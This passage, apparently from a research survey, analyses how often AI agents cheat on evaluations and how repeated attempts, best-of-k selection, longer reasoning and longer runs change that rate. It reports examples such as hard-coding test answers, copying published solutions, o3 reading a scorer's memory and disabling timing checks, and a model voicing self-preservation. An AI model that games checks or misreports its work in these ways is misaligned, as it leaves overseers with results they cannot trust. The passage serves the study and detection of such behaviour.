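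The arithmetic is the same if c includes every pass that the operator would reject on closer inspection. But a measurement of cheating has to separate cheating from passes that result from ordinary gaps in the check, and such gaps are common. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), agents can pass 5.3% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the bug because the tests are too weak. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed after writing all seven tests a task asked for in a new file instead of the required one. The agent hadn't earned its pass, but the paper doesn't count this as reward hacking because nothing indicates that the agent bypassed the grading.

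### Rates from a study of 22 models

In the cybersecurity results from *Every Model Cheats*, the 41.5% pass rate under the ordinary prompt splits into p = 26.1% and c = 15.4%, so the formula gives a cheated share of 37.1%.

If every model had these rates on every challenge, the cheated share would stay at 37% for any k. The chance of ending with a cheated answer would rise from 15% with one attempt to almost 37% with ten. In reality the rates surely vary, and the study can't show how, because each model attempted each challenge only once under each prompt. Its design therefore does not test repeated attempts. These three invented sets of tasks would all produce its overall averages:

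| How the rates vary across tasks | Cheated share, k = 1 | Cheated share, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 26.1% and c = 15.4% on every task | 37% | 37% |
| c = 15.4% on every task; p = 84.6% on 31% of tasks, zero elsewhere | 37% | 70% |
| c = 100% on 15.4% of tasks; p = 30.9% and c = 0 on the rest | 37% | 16% |

Single attempts are also noisy. When a model did not cheat on a challenge under either of two prompts, its result still changed between pass and fail 18.9% of the time. The study therefore advises against drawing conclusions from differences of four challenges or fewer between models. Some differences were larger. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both passed 19 of the 23 challenges, but 8 of Opus 4.8's passes were honest, compared with 15 of GPT-5.5's.

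The estimate of c is probably somewhat high. In the study, a pass counts as cheated if the agent cheated at any point, and searching the web for a published solution counts as cheating even if the search finds nothing useful. Some agents may have solved the challenge themselves after an unsuccessful search.

Results from the other two prompts show that p and c are not independent. Telling the agent not to search for the solution or read the flag directly reduced the cheated share from 37.1% to 14.7% and raised the average honest pass rate from 26.1% to 36.0%. A stricter prompt, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, reduced the cheated share to 5.9% and raised the average honest pass rate to 34.4%. Some attempts that would otherwise have involved cheating apparently became honest passes, so the prompts reduced the cheated share by raising p as well as by lowering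 c. Under the stricter prompt, web searches for solutions became much rarer, but attempts to find the flag in the agent's own test environment rose from 15 cases to 20.

*X-Coder* (2026), which trains a model on competitive programming, found a very different relation between q and c. The researchers inspected four attempts at each of 175 problems. Sixty of the 700 attempts contained a cheating pattern, usually hard-coded answers to the sample cases in the problem statement. Of these, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct general solution. So q was 8.6%, but c was close to zero because the checker used cases the model had not seen.

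But "close to zero" may not be low enough for many attempts at a hard problem. Even if all 700 attempts were independent, finding no true cheated passes would be compatible with a c of up to about 0.4%. On a problem where p is 0.5%, a c that high would make nearly half the passes cheats.

### What held-out tests catch

The hidden tests in *X-Coder* are held-out tests, which check a solution on cases that the agent never had access to. A program that only stores the visible answers should fail them. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) measured how well such tests work for coding agents. They gave an agent ten minutes for each of 154 hard competition problems. The agent worked in a folder that contained the problem, a solution template, a file of test cases with expected outputs, and the script that ran the tests. It could read and edit all four files, which made cheating easy.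 The researchers had held out 30% of each problem's test cases, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agent.

Nine of the problems were ambiguous or contradictory. For example, one problem allowed any positive integer as the first number of an answer, but the checker accepted only 20250126. On these nine, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers four times, Anthropic's Claude Code three times and Google's Gemini CLI twice. On the other 145, clear cheating was rare, with one case for Codex, three for Claude Code and one for Gemini CLI. Claude Code also submitted 30 "heuristic" solutions, such as a program that solved small inputs properly and printed 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues call these solutions misaligned but do not call them reward hacking.

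Claude Code's results on the 145 unambiguous problems, converted here from percentages to counts, show what the held-out tests added:

| Type of solution | Passed the visible tests | Also passed the held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 63 | 61 |
| Heuristic | 6 | 3 |
| Reward hacking | 1 | 0 |

The held-out tests removed four of the seven unwanted passes and two legitimate ones, reducing the unwanted share from 10% to 5%. If an operator retries until an attempt also passes the held-out tests, those tests become part of the checker. The three-outcome formula still applies, with a lower c, and the remaining heuristic solutions can still build up over many attempts. To estimate how many kept answers are cheats, the operator needs tests it did not use to choose them.

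Failing a held-out test doesn't prove that an agent cheated. Across all three agents and 154 problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest solutions that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

The same difficulty is greater in larger projects. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build systems ranging from a small file parser to an operating system. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combined features that the specification already required. In the clearest case of cheating, Codex was asked to write a C compiler and stored the expected outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Deliberate exploits like this were rare. A more typical result was a database that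 passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the agent had built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the two scores a "reward hacking gap", although they say the database agent was not deliberately hacking.

Adding combined-feature tests to the visible set reduced the gap for the database task from 35 percentage points to 9, but increased it by 25 points for the compiler.

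### What held-out tests miss

Some shortcuts also pass the held-out tests. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test because the problem's original test cases were poorly chosen, and a random sample of them had the same weakness. On the ambiguous problems, each of the three agents had one reward hack that passed every test. Held-out tests also don't reveal cheating in failed attempts. Two of Claude Code's three hard-coding attempts on unambiguous problems failed even the visible tests, so an audit of only the passing solutions would have missed them.

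Held-out tests are least useful when the agent copies a correct answer. CAISI found that o3 had fixed bugs by downloading a newer version of the software that already contained the fixes. The copied code would pass any fair test of whether the bugs were gone. Similarly, a flag copied from a published walkthrough is the correct flag. Under the ordinary prompt in *Every Model Cheats*, 161 of the 167 attempts with cheating involved web search, so testing the submitted answers more thoroughly would have caught very little of the cheating.

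To find copying, an evaluator has to examine what the agent did as well as what it submitted. Gabor and colleagues also used language-model judges. Their GPT-5 judge missed no reward hacking on the unambiguous problems, but it was given only the problem and the final solution, and there were just 12 confirmed cases across both kinds of problem. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited 1,300 long coding runs using a judge that read the full record of each run. The judge assigned a suspicion score of about 0.3 for a first exploit-like action and at least 0.85 if the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass of the checker. This scoring helps to separate attempted cheating from cheating that could have produced a pass.

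Long transcripts are harder to audit. In *Every Model Cheats*, the judge model worked well on short transcripts but overlooked cheating in those with more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. The researchers therefore added a program that searched every transcript for suspicious commands and queries. They then had the judge reconsider anything it had missed and reviewed the remaining disagreements by hand.

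## Keeping the attempt with the highest score

Many tasks end in a score instead of a pass or a fail. For example, the agent may have to make a program run faster, or a second model may rate each answer. An operator who makes k attempts then usually keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose every successful cheat outscores every honest attempt. The kept attempt is a cheat whenever at least one of the k attempts cheats successfully, so the chance is

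1 − (1 − c)^k

This is the any-attempt formula with c in place of q. If c is 2%, the chance is 2% with one attempt, 18% with ten and 87% with a hundred. With a pass/fail checker, the share of passes on a single task that come from cheating does not change with k.

In a less extreme case, a small fraction h of attempts are honest and score higher than the cheats. The operator then keeps a cheat if at least one of the k attempts is a cheat and no honest attempt scores higher. The probability of this is (1 − h)^k − (1 − h − c)^k. The table compares the cases for c = 2%.

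| How cheats score | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above every honest attempt | 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Below the best 0.5% of attempts, which are honest, and above the rest | 2% | 17% | 53% | 0.7% |
| Level with honest passes (pass/fail, p = 20%) | 2% | 8% | 9% | 9% |

In the second row, the chance of keeping a cheat peaks at about 54% near k = 80, then falls because a larger set of attempts is more likely to include a rare, excellent honest one. With enough attempts, whether a cheat is kept depends only on which kind of attempt gets the very highest scores.

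### Why selecting on an imperfect score can backfire

Most research on this kind of selection concerns reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. A reward model gives each response a score, which serves as a proxy for its true quality. Choosing the highest-scoring response from more attempts can make true quality level off or fall while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

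Random noise in the score is not enough to make quality fall. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Then a response that scores one point higher is, on average, half a point better. The kept response's score tends to be higher than its true quality, but that quality still rises on average as k increases. For quality to fall, the score has to become more misleading among the highest-scoring responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model that learned to favour longer answers because they were better in its training data, and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

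Researchers usually measure the amount of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the kept responses and ordinary ones. This is the average, over kept responses, of the logarithm of how much likelier selection has made them. For best-of-k it is

log k − (k − 1)/k

with natural logarithms, which gives 1.40 for k = 10 and 3.62 for k = 100. To derive it, replace each response's score by its percentile u, a number between 0 and 1. Ordinary responses are spread evenly over the percentiles, while the highest of k has density k × u^(k−1). A response at percentile u is therefore k × u^(k−1) times as likely as before. The average of log u over kept responses is −1/k, so the average of log k + (k − 1) log u is the expression above.

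The formula is exact if scores are continuous and different responses never tie. Ties make the distance smaller than the formula gives. For example, if a pass/fail checker passes 22% of attempts, selection can make a passing attempt at most 1/0.22 times as likely, so the distance can't exceed ln(1/0.22), or about 1.51, for any k.

### The curve from 2022 and an update

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of over-optimisation. Human ratings were too expensive, so they instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then picked the response with the highest proxy score and checked its gold score.

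Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold score under best-of-k followed the curve

d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. They chose this form using data up to k = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to k = 60,000. Larger proxy models gave higher peaks, and so did more training data, although there was little improvement over guessing with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

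On this curve, over-optimisation sets in slowly because the distance grows only with the logarithm of k. If the gain peaks at k = 100, 74% of the peak gain remains at k = 10,000, and the kept response doesn't become worse than an ordinary one until k is about 5 million.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. The best gain at any k grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. That square root rises by only 40% between their smallest and largest datasets. For their smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root.

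Their theoretical model, in which response qualities are independent draws from a bell curve, suggests a reason. If M is the number of comparisons, the smaller of log M and the KL distance limits the achievable gain in this model. Selecting beyond a distance of about log M therefore brings no further gain and can do harm. Keeping the highest-scoring of k attempts gives a distance close to log k − 1, so the largest useful k grows roughly in proportion to M.

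### Choosing how hard to select

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses percentiles to explain why true quality rises and then falls as the number of responses, k, increases. Let r(u) be the true quality of a response at percentile u of the proxy score. The expected quality of the highest-scoring response is the average of r(u) weighted by k × u^(k−1). As k increases, the weight moves towards the top percentiles. If r(u) rises over most of the range but falls near the top, the first few extra responses help by replacing poor ones. Later ones do harm because they make it more likely that the kept response has a score that overstates its quality. The paper compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

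They describe four possible patterns as k increases: true quality can keep improving, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. They also present a proof that there is at most one turning point for any bounded true quality. This claim appears to be too strong. Suppose the lowest-scoring half of attempts are bad, the next 47.5% are good, the next 2% are cheats and the top 0.5% are good. The chance of keeping a good attempt is 48% at k = 1, 87% at k = 5, 47% at k = 100 and 99% at k = 1,000, so there are two turning points. The proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with k. There is at most one peak if r(u) itself rises and then falls, which may be common for reward models.

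An operator can avoid over-optimisation by making fewer attempts or by selecting less strictly among them. Khalaf and colleagues consider two alternatives to ordinary best-of-k:

- Soft Best-of-n makes a fixed number of attempts and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If λ is zero, every attempt is equally likely. If λ is very large, the method always keeps the highest score. For two attempts that score 0.9 and 1.0, a λ of 10 gives the better one a 73% chance.
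- Best-of-Poisson keeps the highest score but makes the number of attempts random: one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The operator can adjust μ smoothly, and has only this one setting to choose.

In theory, reweighting all possible responses by e^(λ × score) gives the best trade-off between a high average score and a small KL distance. This is impractical for a language model because it requires a sum over every possible response. If scores are first converted to percentiles, the KL distance of Best-of-Poisson is at most 0.007 larger than this ideal at the same average score.

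The HedgeTune algorithm chooses k, λ or μ. It takes responses whose proxy scores and true quality are both known, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and finds the setting at which a little more selection would leave average true quality unchanged. For best-of-k, this is where the average of r(u) × (1 + k log u) over kept responses is zero. The factor in brackets is positive only for percentiles above e^(−1/k). At k = 100 that is the 99th percentile, so HedgeTune needs data on how the true quality of the top 1% of responses compares with that of the rest.

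Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They made the proxy equal to true quality except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. Even when this affected only the top 5%, the responses chosen by Soft Best-of-n with a well-chosen λ had about 10% higher true quality than those chosen by ordinary best-of-k, once there were around 50 or more attempts.

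The second test was more realistic. They trained small proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model. In some cases they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where true quality rose and then fell, tuning k, λ or μ found the peak. In some runs the proxy disagreed with true quality throughout, and not selecting at all worked best.

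HedgeTune needs measurements of true quality, which is a serious limitation. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration with a stronger but more expensive judge. This would help against cheating only if the judge recognised the cheats and the calibration set contained some. If successful cheats make up 0.1% of attempts, a set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. HedgeTune would then have no data showing that a large k was risky.

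### When more samples stop helping

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how large k can be before errors in the score outweigh the benefit. If true quality is between 0 and 1, the expected loss compared with a target policy is at most roughly

C × log(1/ε)/k + √(k × ε²)

ignoring constant factors, once k is somewhat larger than C. Here ε is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the score on ordinary responses. C, the "coverage", measures how rare the target's responses are in ordinary sampling. If the target is always to answer correctly and 10% of ordinary answers are correct, C is 10.

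The first term falls with k because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a response whose score is far too high. Ignoring the logarithm, the two terms balance when k is around (C/ε)^(2/3), which is 100 for C = 10 and ε = 0.01. If answers are simply right or wrong, a tighter result applies in which the first term shrinks exponentially, and the best k is closer to C × log(1/ε), or 46 in this example.

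The second term can be applied to cheating. Suppose the score is exactly right for honest attempts but gives 1 to cheats, whose true value is 0. The mean squared error ε² then equals c. If c = 0.01%, the root mean squared error ε is 0.01, and the score would do very well in an ordinary test. But if these cheats get the highest scores, the chance of keeping one is 1% at k = 100 and 63% at k = 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case the loss grows about as fast as the second term.

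They propose a different selection method, which weights each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, gives no weight to responses below the cut-off, and picks one at random using these weights. A separate setting controls how cautious the method is, and if that setting is held fixed, the guaranteed quality doesn't decline as the number of samples grows. In ordinary best-of-k, by contrast, k determines both how many responses there are to choose from and how strongly the operator trusts the score.

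Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on school mathematics questions answered by the small model Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest of four reward models, choosing the best of 8,192 responses lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to ordinary sampling, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the strongest reward model, best-of-k raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%, so best-of-k did at least as well. Across tasks, many of the differences were too small to be statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the answers were either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-k can be nearly optimal in that case.

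### Suspiciously high scores from agents

Besides writing responses that a reward model overrates, an agent can interfere with the scoring. In one of METR's tests, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, which the system had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so the program appeared to run almost instantly. In another test, o3 changed what "equals" meant, so that any answer matched the correct one. An honest program takes time to do its calculations, so no honest attempt could match these scores. The first row of the table above, where cheats outscore everything else, therefore describes some real tasks reasonably well.

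In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR looked for cheating on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, by inspecting runs with unusually high scores by hand. It found cheating in three families of tasks. METR then inspected every run in those families and found far more cases, because many attempts at cheating had failed. The highest-scoring runs include the cheats that best-of-k is likely to keep, but not these failed attempts.

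METR could not detect cheating by looking for high scores on its other suite, HCAST, because no HCAST score can exceed 1 and many tasks are pass or fail. Instead, METR had a second model flag suspicious runs and checked them by hand. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of HCAST runs. Its rate on RE-Bench was at least 30%, more than 43 times as high, and on one task it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. But RE-Bench tasks are also harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an open-ended score.

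METR also tried both detection methods on the same RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both found the same two cases of cheating, the second model found two more, and the search for high scores found one more. Because the results overlapped so little, METR thinks its counts may be significant underestimates.

Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR tried several instructions on one task, with 20 runs each, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt described the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. By contrast, in the cybersecurity tests in *Every Model Cheats*, a similar instruction more than halved the share of passes that involved cheating.

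### Search that builds on the best attempt

Some systems build later attempts on earlier ones. In evolutionary search, for example, a program has the agent make a batch of attempts, keeps the highest-scoring one, and asks the agent to improve it in the next round. If cheats always score highest and the agent never removes them, 20 rounds of 10 attempts at c = 2% end with a cheat 98% of the time, the same as best-of-200.

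Unlike in best-of-k, later attempts inherit the cheat. Once a round ends with a cheating program, almost every later program will contain the same cheat, even if the agent never adds another. Someone auditing all the attempts would see the share that contain a cheat rise, and could mistake this for the agent becoming more willing to cheat.

Searching in rounds can also make complicated cheats much easier to find. Suppose a cheat needs two separate changes, and each has a 2% chance of appearing in an attempt. A fresh attempt has a 0.04% chance of containing both, so finding the complete cheat takes 2,500 attempts on average. If the first change raises the score by itself, the search keeps it and then needs only the second, which reduces the average to about 100 attempts in total. The graphics program that o3 wrote both disabled the timer's waiting step and copied the answer. Disabling the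 waiting step would probably have made even an honest program look faster, so a search could have kept that change before finding a way to copy the answer.

### From reward models to deliberate cheating

The percentile argument applies to cheating as well as to honest mistakes, since it doesn't matter why a high score is misleading. Gao and colleagues' fitted curve is much less likely to apply to cheating, because it describes average quality under a reward model whose errors grow gradually as selection gets stronger, while successful cheats can be rare, worthless and at the very top of the score range. Going from one attempt to a hundred covers the same KL distance in both cases, but with c = 2% it can raise the chance of keeping a cheat from 2% to 87%. A limit on KL distance that works well for a reward model may therefore give little protection against cheating.

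Gao and colleagues distinguished errors that a reward model makes on its own from "adversarial" cases, in which the model being scored manipulates the proxy. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might no longer hold once models could. o3 did something very similar when it rewrote the code that scored it.

Their finding about model size may not carry over either. Increasing the size of the model that wrote the responses from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the gap between its proxy and gold scores. A more capable agent could find exploits that a weaker one would miss, although AISI found no trend between how capable its five models were and how often they cheated.

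The remedies also differ. Training a reward model on more comparisons makes it more accurate, but doesn't stop an agent from editing its scoring program. METR suggests fixing the scoring program whenever a monitor finds an exploit. It warns that training a model against the monitor instead could teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect.

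## Longer reasoning and longer runs by a single agent

Unlike repeating an attempt, using more compute within an attempt can change the chance that any one attempt involves cheating, because the agent has more room to plan and takes more actions.

More reasoning could make a model cheat less if it takes shortcuts without much thought, because it would have a chance to notice that a shortcut is forbidden and reconsider. But if the model arrives at shortcuts by reasoning, more reasoning should help it find them and justify using them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) sets out and tests both hypotheses.

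### Low and high reasoning effort

The researchers built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want, a behaviour they call specification gaming.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the link for rating the conversation more often from hostile customers than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
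| Email assistant | Telling the user to ignore an email about replacing the assistant more often than a similar email about another product |
| Sales | Reaching a sales quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Easy coding problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
| Hard coding problems | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice with a revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score highly |
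| Multiple choice with a rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action that earns a high reward |

They then ran six models at low and high reasoning effort. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. For OpenAI's models and Gemini 3 Pro, they used the developers' "low" and "high" settings.

Averaged over the settings, all six models gamed more often at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The effect was strongest for OpenAI's models. If effort made no difference and each model were equally likely to move either way, there would be a 1.6% chance of all six gaming more at high effort. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because all the models faced the same settings, and a peculiarity of one setting could push several of them in the same direction.

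Results varied by setting, and every model gamed less often at high effort in at least one. In the sales setting, the two Claude models recorded invalid sales less often when they reasoned more, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded them more often. The average therefore depends partly on which eight settings the researchers chose, and a different eight could plausibly have shown no change with effort.

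The researchers also ran the two Claude models with reasoning turned off, and both then had their highest gaming rate or tied for it. So for these models the rate fell from no reasoning to a little, then rose again from a little to a lot. Both hypotheses could be right if a little reasoning stops careless shortcuts and more reasoning helps the models find more deliberate ones. This is a guess, because there were only three levels of effort and the error bars overlap.

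Another problem is that an action counts as gaming only if it scores highly, so in settings such as sales and coding the gaming rate is closer to c, the cheated pass rate, than to the per-attempt rate q. On a hard coding problem, a model trying to satisfy the faulty test must usually solve the rest of the problem as well, and it may manage this only with more reasoning. In that case, more reasoning would raise the measured rate even if the model tried to cheat no more often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues limited this problem by choosing exploits that need little skill, though the hard coding problems look like an exception.

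### Training a model to reason

The same paper's larger and more widely reported result concerns training. It compared four pairs of open-weight models, where the second model in each pair was the first after reinforcement learning on reasoning, which rewards a model for reasoning its way to good answers. Gaming rates were 32% to 170% higher after this training, in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

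*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a similar difference on multi-step tasks that contained shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models share an architecture and initial training but differ in all their later training.

Neither comparison measures the effect of giving one finished model more tokens. That effect is easy to confuse with the effect of training, because models trained in this way also tend to write much more before they answer. A plot of cheating against reasoning length for a mixture of reasoning and non-reasoning models would probably slope upwards even if extra reasoning did not change how often any of them cheated.

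In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was efficient or practical. This seems to support the idea that models reason their way into shortcuts, but the sample includes only runs in which the model cheated. It therefore leaves out any run in which reasoning led the model to reject a shortcut. To compare the two hypotheses, a researcher would need to know how often models considered a shortcut and rejected it.

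### Reasoning length and confusion

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes a model perform worse. Most of the results concern accuracy, but the study also used an existing set of questions about traits such as self-preservation. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed a stronger wish for self-preservation when it reasoned for longer, though the pattern differed between models. This is only indirect evidence about cheating, because expressing a wish to keep operating is very different from an act such as opening an answer file.

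Their method is more useful here because they varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the imposed version, they told the model how much to reason. For most models they used phrases such as "think harder" together with a token budget, and for OpenAI's models they used the built-in effort levels. In the natural version, they did not mention length. They collected five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared the accuracy of each rank.

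When reasoning length varies naturally, its effect on accuracy is hard to judge, because confusion can cause both long reasoning and wrong answers. For example, the prompt in one of their tasks says that you have, say, an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant mathematics, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. When the researchers added more irrelevant material, the models reasoned for longer and made more mistakes, although the question was no harder.

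Ranking several responses to the same question controls for differences between questions, but not for differences between responses. If a model gets sidetracked in one response, it will write more and be more likely to answer wrongly. Imposing a length avoids this problem because the researcher decides which responses should be long.

The two versions sometimes gave different results. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest natural responses to 30% in its longest, but it did not fall like this when the researchers imposed the length. This would happen if confusion caused both the longer responses and the errors. On logic puzzles, o3-mini became more accurate when told to reason for longer, although its naturally longer responses were less accurate. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the counting questions fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both versions,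 so the extra reasoning itself probably did that model some harm.

Experiments that impose a reasoning length also have weaknesses. Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the token budget they requested and the number of tokens the model wrote. Telling a model to think harder may also suggest that the question is difficult, which could affect its behaviour separately from any extra reasoning.

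The same objection applies to cheating. An agent that can't find an honest solution will probably reason for longer, and it may also be more likely to cheat, so a correlation between longer reasoning and cheating in an operator's logs is weak evidence that one causes the other. The experiment with low and high effort is better evidence because the researchers set the effort themselves.

### A constant risk per action

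A longer run gives an agent more actions as well as more text. Suppose each action has the same small chance r of being the first to involve cheating, whatever has happened before. By the any-attempt formula, with actions in place of attempts, the chance that a run of n actions contains cheating is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of cheating on each action, independent of its other actions, the chance that it cheats at least once is about 10% over 100 actions and 63% over 1,000. On this baseline, longer runs should contain cheating more often even if the agent is no more inclined to cheat at the end of a run than at the start.

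The risk would be rising if an agent that had not yet cheated became more likely to do so with each further action. The table compares three invented agents whose cheating rates over 100 actions are almost identical.

| Risk on each action | 100 actions | 300 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| Starts near zero and rises by 0.002 percentage points per action | 10% | 60% | over 99.9% |
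| 1% for the first ten actions, then zero | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An evaluation with runs of 100 actions could not distinguish these agents unless it recorded when the cheating happened. To estimate the risk during part of a run, an evaluator can divide the number of runs that first cheat in that part by the number that reach it without having cheated. For example, if 800 of 1,000 runs are still going and have not cheated after 100 actions, and eight of them first cheat during the next ten actions, the risk is about 0.1% per action. If later estimates are higher, the risk is rising among the remaining runs, but this could be because runs on easy tasks finish early and those on difficult tasks remain.

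The total length of a run is a poor substitute for this calculation, because cheating can end a run early. In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent has to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 found a file containing the answers and copied them in two calls. If all the cheating on a task looked like this, the shortest runs would contain the most cheating, even if each extra action added to the risk.

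It may help to split the risk into finding a shortcut and deciding to use it. Phan and colleagues did this when comparing older and newer models. On matched tasks from CheatBench, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found the planted clue less often than three newer models, and were also less likely to cheat once they had found it. Longer runs would presumably increase the chance of finding a clue, whether or not they affect the decision to use it.

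Suppose an agent has a 1% chance per action of finding a shortcut. When it finds one, it decides once whether to use it, and has a 20% chance of doing so. The chance of cheating is 13% after 100 actions and levels off at 20%. The risk per action falls over the run because most agents have already found the shortcut and turned it down. The constant-risk formula, fitted to the first 100 actions, would predict about 74% after 1,000 actions instead of 20%.

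### Longer chains of tasks

The Reward Hacking Benchmark probably contains the most direct published test of how run length affects cheating. It has four families of tasks (data processing, log analysis, performance optimisation and file reconstruction), each with six steps. Agents did the steps either separately or in a chain, where each step depends on earlier results. In the log chain, for example, the agent identifies an unusual period, extracts identifiers from it and matches them to other records. An exploit counts whether or not the answer is correct.

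Thaman tested 13 models. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps and rose moderately up to four. They jumped at five steps, to an average of 8.1%, then levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven. The rise was much steeper for models whose training focused on reasoning.

A constant risk per step does not fit this pattern well. An exploit rate of 8.1% over five steps implies a risk of 1.7% per step, and so rates of 3.3% over two steps, 6.5% over four and 11% over seven. In the benchmark, the rate jumped between four and five steps and did not increase afterwards. A risk that rises steadily with the number of steps would not produce this pattern either.

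Thaman attributes the jump at the fifth step to hidden checks. In the first four steps, agents can check their own work, for instance by counting records or validating a format. In the fifth step of every family, the grader uses data or tests that the agent cannot see. The agent has to submit work without knowing whether it will pass, which could make a shortcut more attractive. If this explanation is right, a five-step chain without hidden checks should not show the jump.

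Thaman also built chains from much smaller tasks, such as validating dates or comparing version numbers, and reports the same general trend at lower rates, averaging 2.3% at five steps. Those tasks have no special hidden step at position five, so if the same jump appeared there, hidden checks can't be the whole explanation. But the rise in the small tasks may have been more gradual, which would not conflict with that explanation.

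The sample is also small. Each model attempted five chains of each length, or 65 chains per length across all 13 models, so 8.1% is about five chains with an exploit. It isn't exactly a whole number of chains, so the average may have been calculated another way. The 95% confidence interval for five chains out of 65 is roughly 3% to 17%. Time limits could also contribute. Each task had a 15-minute limit, and if that applied to a whole chain, a five-step chain left only three minutes per step.

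A second comparison in the benchmark tests the constant-risk model better. Every step has a standard and a hard version with the same opportunities to cheat. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones. If the risk per call were constant, the cheating rate on the hard version should be 1 − (1 − standard rate)^(23/12). The table gives this prediction for five of the AI models.

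| Model | Standard version | Hard version, predicted | Hard version, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11.8% | 21.4% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 7.3% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

For the seven models with the highest rates, the predicted rate is within three percentage points of the measured rate. Extra length alone could therefore account for most of the increase in these models, even if they were no more likely to cheat on each call. For the other six, the measured rate is more than double the prediction, although some of these increases are individually too small to be statistically significant.

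This calculation is rough because the 12 and 23 calls are for successful honest work, and the runs in which models cheated may have had different lengths. The hard versions also have larger datasets, more decoys and tighter limits, so the added difficulty alone could have caused the same increase. Thaman attributes the increase to difficulty, and argues that models exploit shortcuts when honest solutions become complicated enough by comparison.

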